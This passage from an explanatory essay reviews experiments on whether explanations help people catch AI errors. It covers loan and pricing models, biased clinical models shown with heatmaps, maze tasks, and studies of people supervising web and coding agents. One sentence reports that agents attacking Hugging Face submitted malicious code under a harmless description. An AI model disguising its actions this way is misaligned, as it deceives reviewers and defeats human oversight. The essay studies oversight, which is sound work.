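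People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better on average by copying their model's predictions.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers therefore invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the model's weights could have calculated this difference, yet they corrected the price less than people who saw a black box. By a rough conversion of the test statistics, the gap between the groups was about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small, and about 0.3 in a second experiment with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth.

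The gap disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they warned half of the 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model. Warned participants corrected the model more, and seeing the weights made no significant difference for them.

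Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found the model's weakness by reading its weights. Being able to read the model helped people looking for faults, but not people pricing one apartment after another. The same could easily happen at the lender. A reviewer with the two-unit network's formulas would soon find that it approves a person with no income, while a busy loan officer with the same formulas might approve the loan.

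### Explanations and wrong advice

Many studies have found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. But in the studies that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the system did better alone than with a person. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time. In such a study, an explanation can raise a team's score just by persuading people to agree with the system.

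Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and answering questions from law school admission tests. They recruited 1,626 people online, though some failed the screening questions, and paid bonuses for accuracy. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short argument.

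On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Working together, they reached 89%. When people also saw explanations, the figure was 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either. Even explanations that one of the researchers had prepared by hand did no better.

On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining only the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The average hides these effects because they offset each other. Suppose the AI is right in 84 cases out of 100, and explanations raise people's accuracy by 1 percentage point on those cases but lower it by 5 points on the other 16. People gain 0.84 correct answers on the first group and lose 0.80 on the second, so overall accuracy hardly changes. On the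 book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes unaided.

Doctors have more training and more at stake than online workers. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose the causes of patients' respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray a model relied on most.

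| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | 63.9% |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss. The study's conclusion that explanations "did not mitigate" the damage is therefore slightly stronger than the interval supports. But the heatmaps clearly did not solve the problem, since clinicians who saw them still did significantly worse than they had without any AI.

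The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To recognize the bias from this clue, a clinician had to notice that the model was relying on bone density, remember that bone density falls with age, and conclude that the model was treating age as a sign of pneumonia. A written warning that the model flagged everyone over 80 as likely to have pneumonia would have been much easier to use, but someone would first have had to discover the bias.

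Heatmaps may add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The last increase was not statistically significant.

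### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking a machine's advice against the benefits, though not always consciously, so their trust in a machine that gives reasons is not inevitable. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time, suggested an exit and highlighted a path to it as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

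The highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. A small maze is almost as easy to solve as to check, but in a large one, tracing a path is much easier than finding one. Later studies supported this account. Overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when correct answers paid more. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to use than a highlighted path.

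Explanations helped when they made checking the answer much less work than doing the task alone. Highlighting words in a beer review doesn't save that work, because people have to read the review to judge whether the words are representative. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is one reason earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations.

A simple calculation shows that people have less reason to check a system as it becomes more accurate, so its remaining errors are more likely to get through. Suppose a correct answer is worth r to the person checking, the effort of checking is equivalent to losing c, and checking catches every error. If the system is wrong with probability q, the average benefit is (1 − q) × r from accepting everything and r − c from checking everything. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if c is less than q × r. With the maze AI, q is 0.2, so c must be less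 than a fifth of r. If q falls to 0.01, c must be less than a hundredth of r. A loan officer may also gain far less from a correct answer than an applicant loses from a wrongful refusal.

Loans also differ from mazes in what an explanation can prove. A path that runs through a wall proves that the suggested exit is wrong, but a loan officer who learns that postcode lowered an applicant's score still can't tell whether the applicant would repay. The explanation could help the officer object to the use of postcode, which is a judgement about what should count in the decision. Experiments that score people only on accuracy do not measure whether explanations help people make such objections.

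Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which such measures reduced overreliance but also led people to reject correct advice more often. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which gives companies little commercial reason to adopt them.

### Checking an agent's work

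Someone who supervises an agent may have to check dozens of steps as well as the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent lists its planned steps, describes each action and saves screenshots. In the first study, employees of a large technology company gave it several tasks at once and could change its plan or take control at any time.

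Even with this supervision, the agent and its user got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna appetisers in five of ten, and the savings from annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve. The failed pizza order also included garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items added to the basket, and the participant read the log and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

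The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's actions. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. The researchers then built an interface that listed those requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, which had 12 participants, people using this interface found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (by 0.85 standard deviations). These estimates are rough, and a study this small could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy, but greater confidence in wrong answers is still worrying. People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent's process had looked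 reasonable.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports similar overconfidence among 36 people who supervised a programming agent. Some of the agent's work was correct, some failed visibly and some had silent defects, which produced no obvious sign of failure. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault. Others had the evidence and misinterpreted it, so showing them more of the agent's work would not necessarily have helped.

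Even experienced developers take shortcuts when they review an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which they treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and often work. But one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and a reviewer who relied on the description would have missed it.

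### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An explanation can also teach people something they can use later without the machine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method to extract new concepts from AlphaZero, the self-taught chess system, and collected positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters improved at solving these positions.

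This is encouraging because structural opacity did not prevent people from learning some of AlphaZero's concepts, which nobody had put into it and nobody could have read from a list of its weights. But four players is a very small sample, some of their improvement may have come from practice, and they were among the people in the world best able to learn from chess positions. Learning a concept also doesn't establish whether AlphaZero used it for a particular move, which is closer to what a rejected loan applicant wants to know about her own case.

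### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most proposed explanation methods may never face a test with users at all. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, counted the tests in four steps:

1. They searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of academic publications, for terms such as "explainable AI", and found 18,254 papers.
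2. They kept the 253 that also contained phrases such as "human feedback" or "user interview".
3. They removed 16 that did not present an explanation method, which left 237.
4. Three people scored each remaining paper. They found that 128 had tested the method on people, or 0.7% of the original total.

A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives the number as 126, which is also 0.7%.

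The true share is probably much higher. The researchers did not read the 18,001 papers that were excluded at the second step, and their search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for such a test. The abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper contains "user studies" but none of the required phrases, so the search would apparently have missed an experiment that recruited more than 1,600 people.

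Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one paper in five, still a minority, included a test of its method with users. That survey is probably a better guide to the field's most prominent work.

The tests are often weak. Suh and colleagues found that many asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. In medical imaging, the review that described the neurosurgeons rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

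*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the system's advice was correct, so an explanation that persuaded everyone to accept any advice, right or wrong, would have looked like a success.

### What the public wants

People value explanations even if they don't always use them well. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,475 people in seven studies. Participants wanted AI to be interpretable whether it only advised or made the decision, and cared more about this when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose, they prioritized accuracy over interpretability.

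*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members, that met for five days and voted on three systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. The jurors preferred accuracy in health care. In other settings, they considered explainability at least as important, partly because explanations would help individuals and society learn and improve.

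That difference seems reasonable. A patient mainly wants the right treatment, while a rejected applicant may want to know what to change. But both studies asked people to choose between accuracy and explanation, and if Rudin is right about readable models, a lender may not have to choose. Both studies also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they can't show how people who now use AI agents would answer.

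### What the experiments leave out

Most of the larger experiments used online workers who spent a short time on an unfamiliar task. Participants in the maze studies usually earned $4 for 20 minutes, and those who judged reviews took 13 minutes on average. A loan officer who used the same system for years might learn its weaknesses or stop checking it. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians were doing familiar work, but they worked from written cases, so they couldn't examine a patient and their mistakes couldn't harm one.

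These experiments rarely include the people affected by the decisions. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, 80 psychology students played patients for course credit. A simulated system diagnosed them with irritable bowel syndrome, then changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease when their symptoms got worse. Satisfaction and trust are also doubtful measures of success, since a patient can be satisfied with a convincing explanation of the wrong diagnosis.

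None of these experiments tested whether an explanation helps someone get a wrong decision overturned, although Vredenburgh bases her case for a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy. An insurer could test this by randomly choosing which patients receive the main reason for a denial, then counting how many in each group appeal and how many win. If one patient in 500 appeals, the rate cited in the nH Predict lawsuit, a trial with about 12,000 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.
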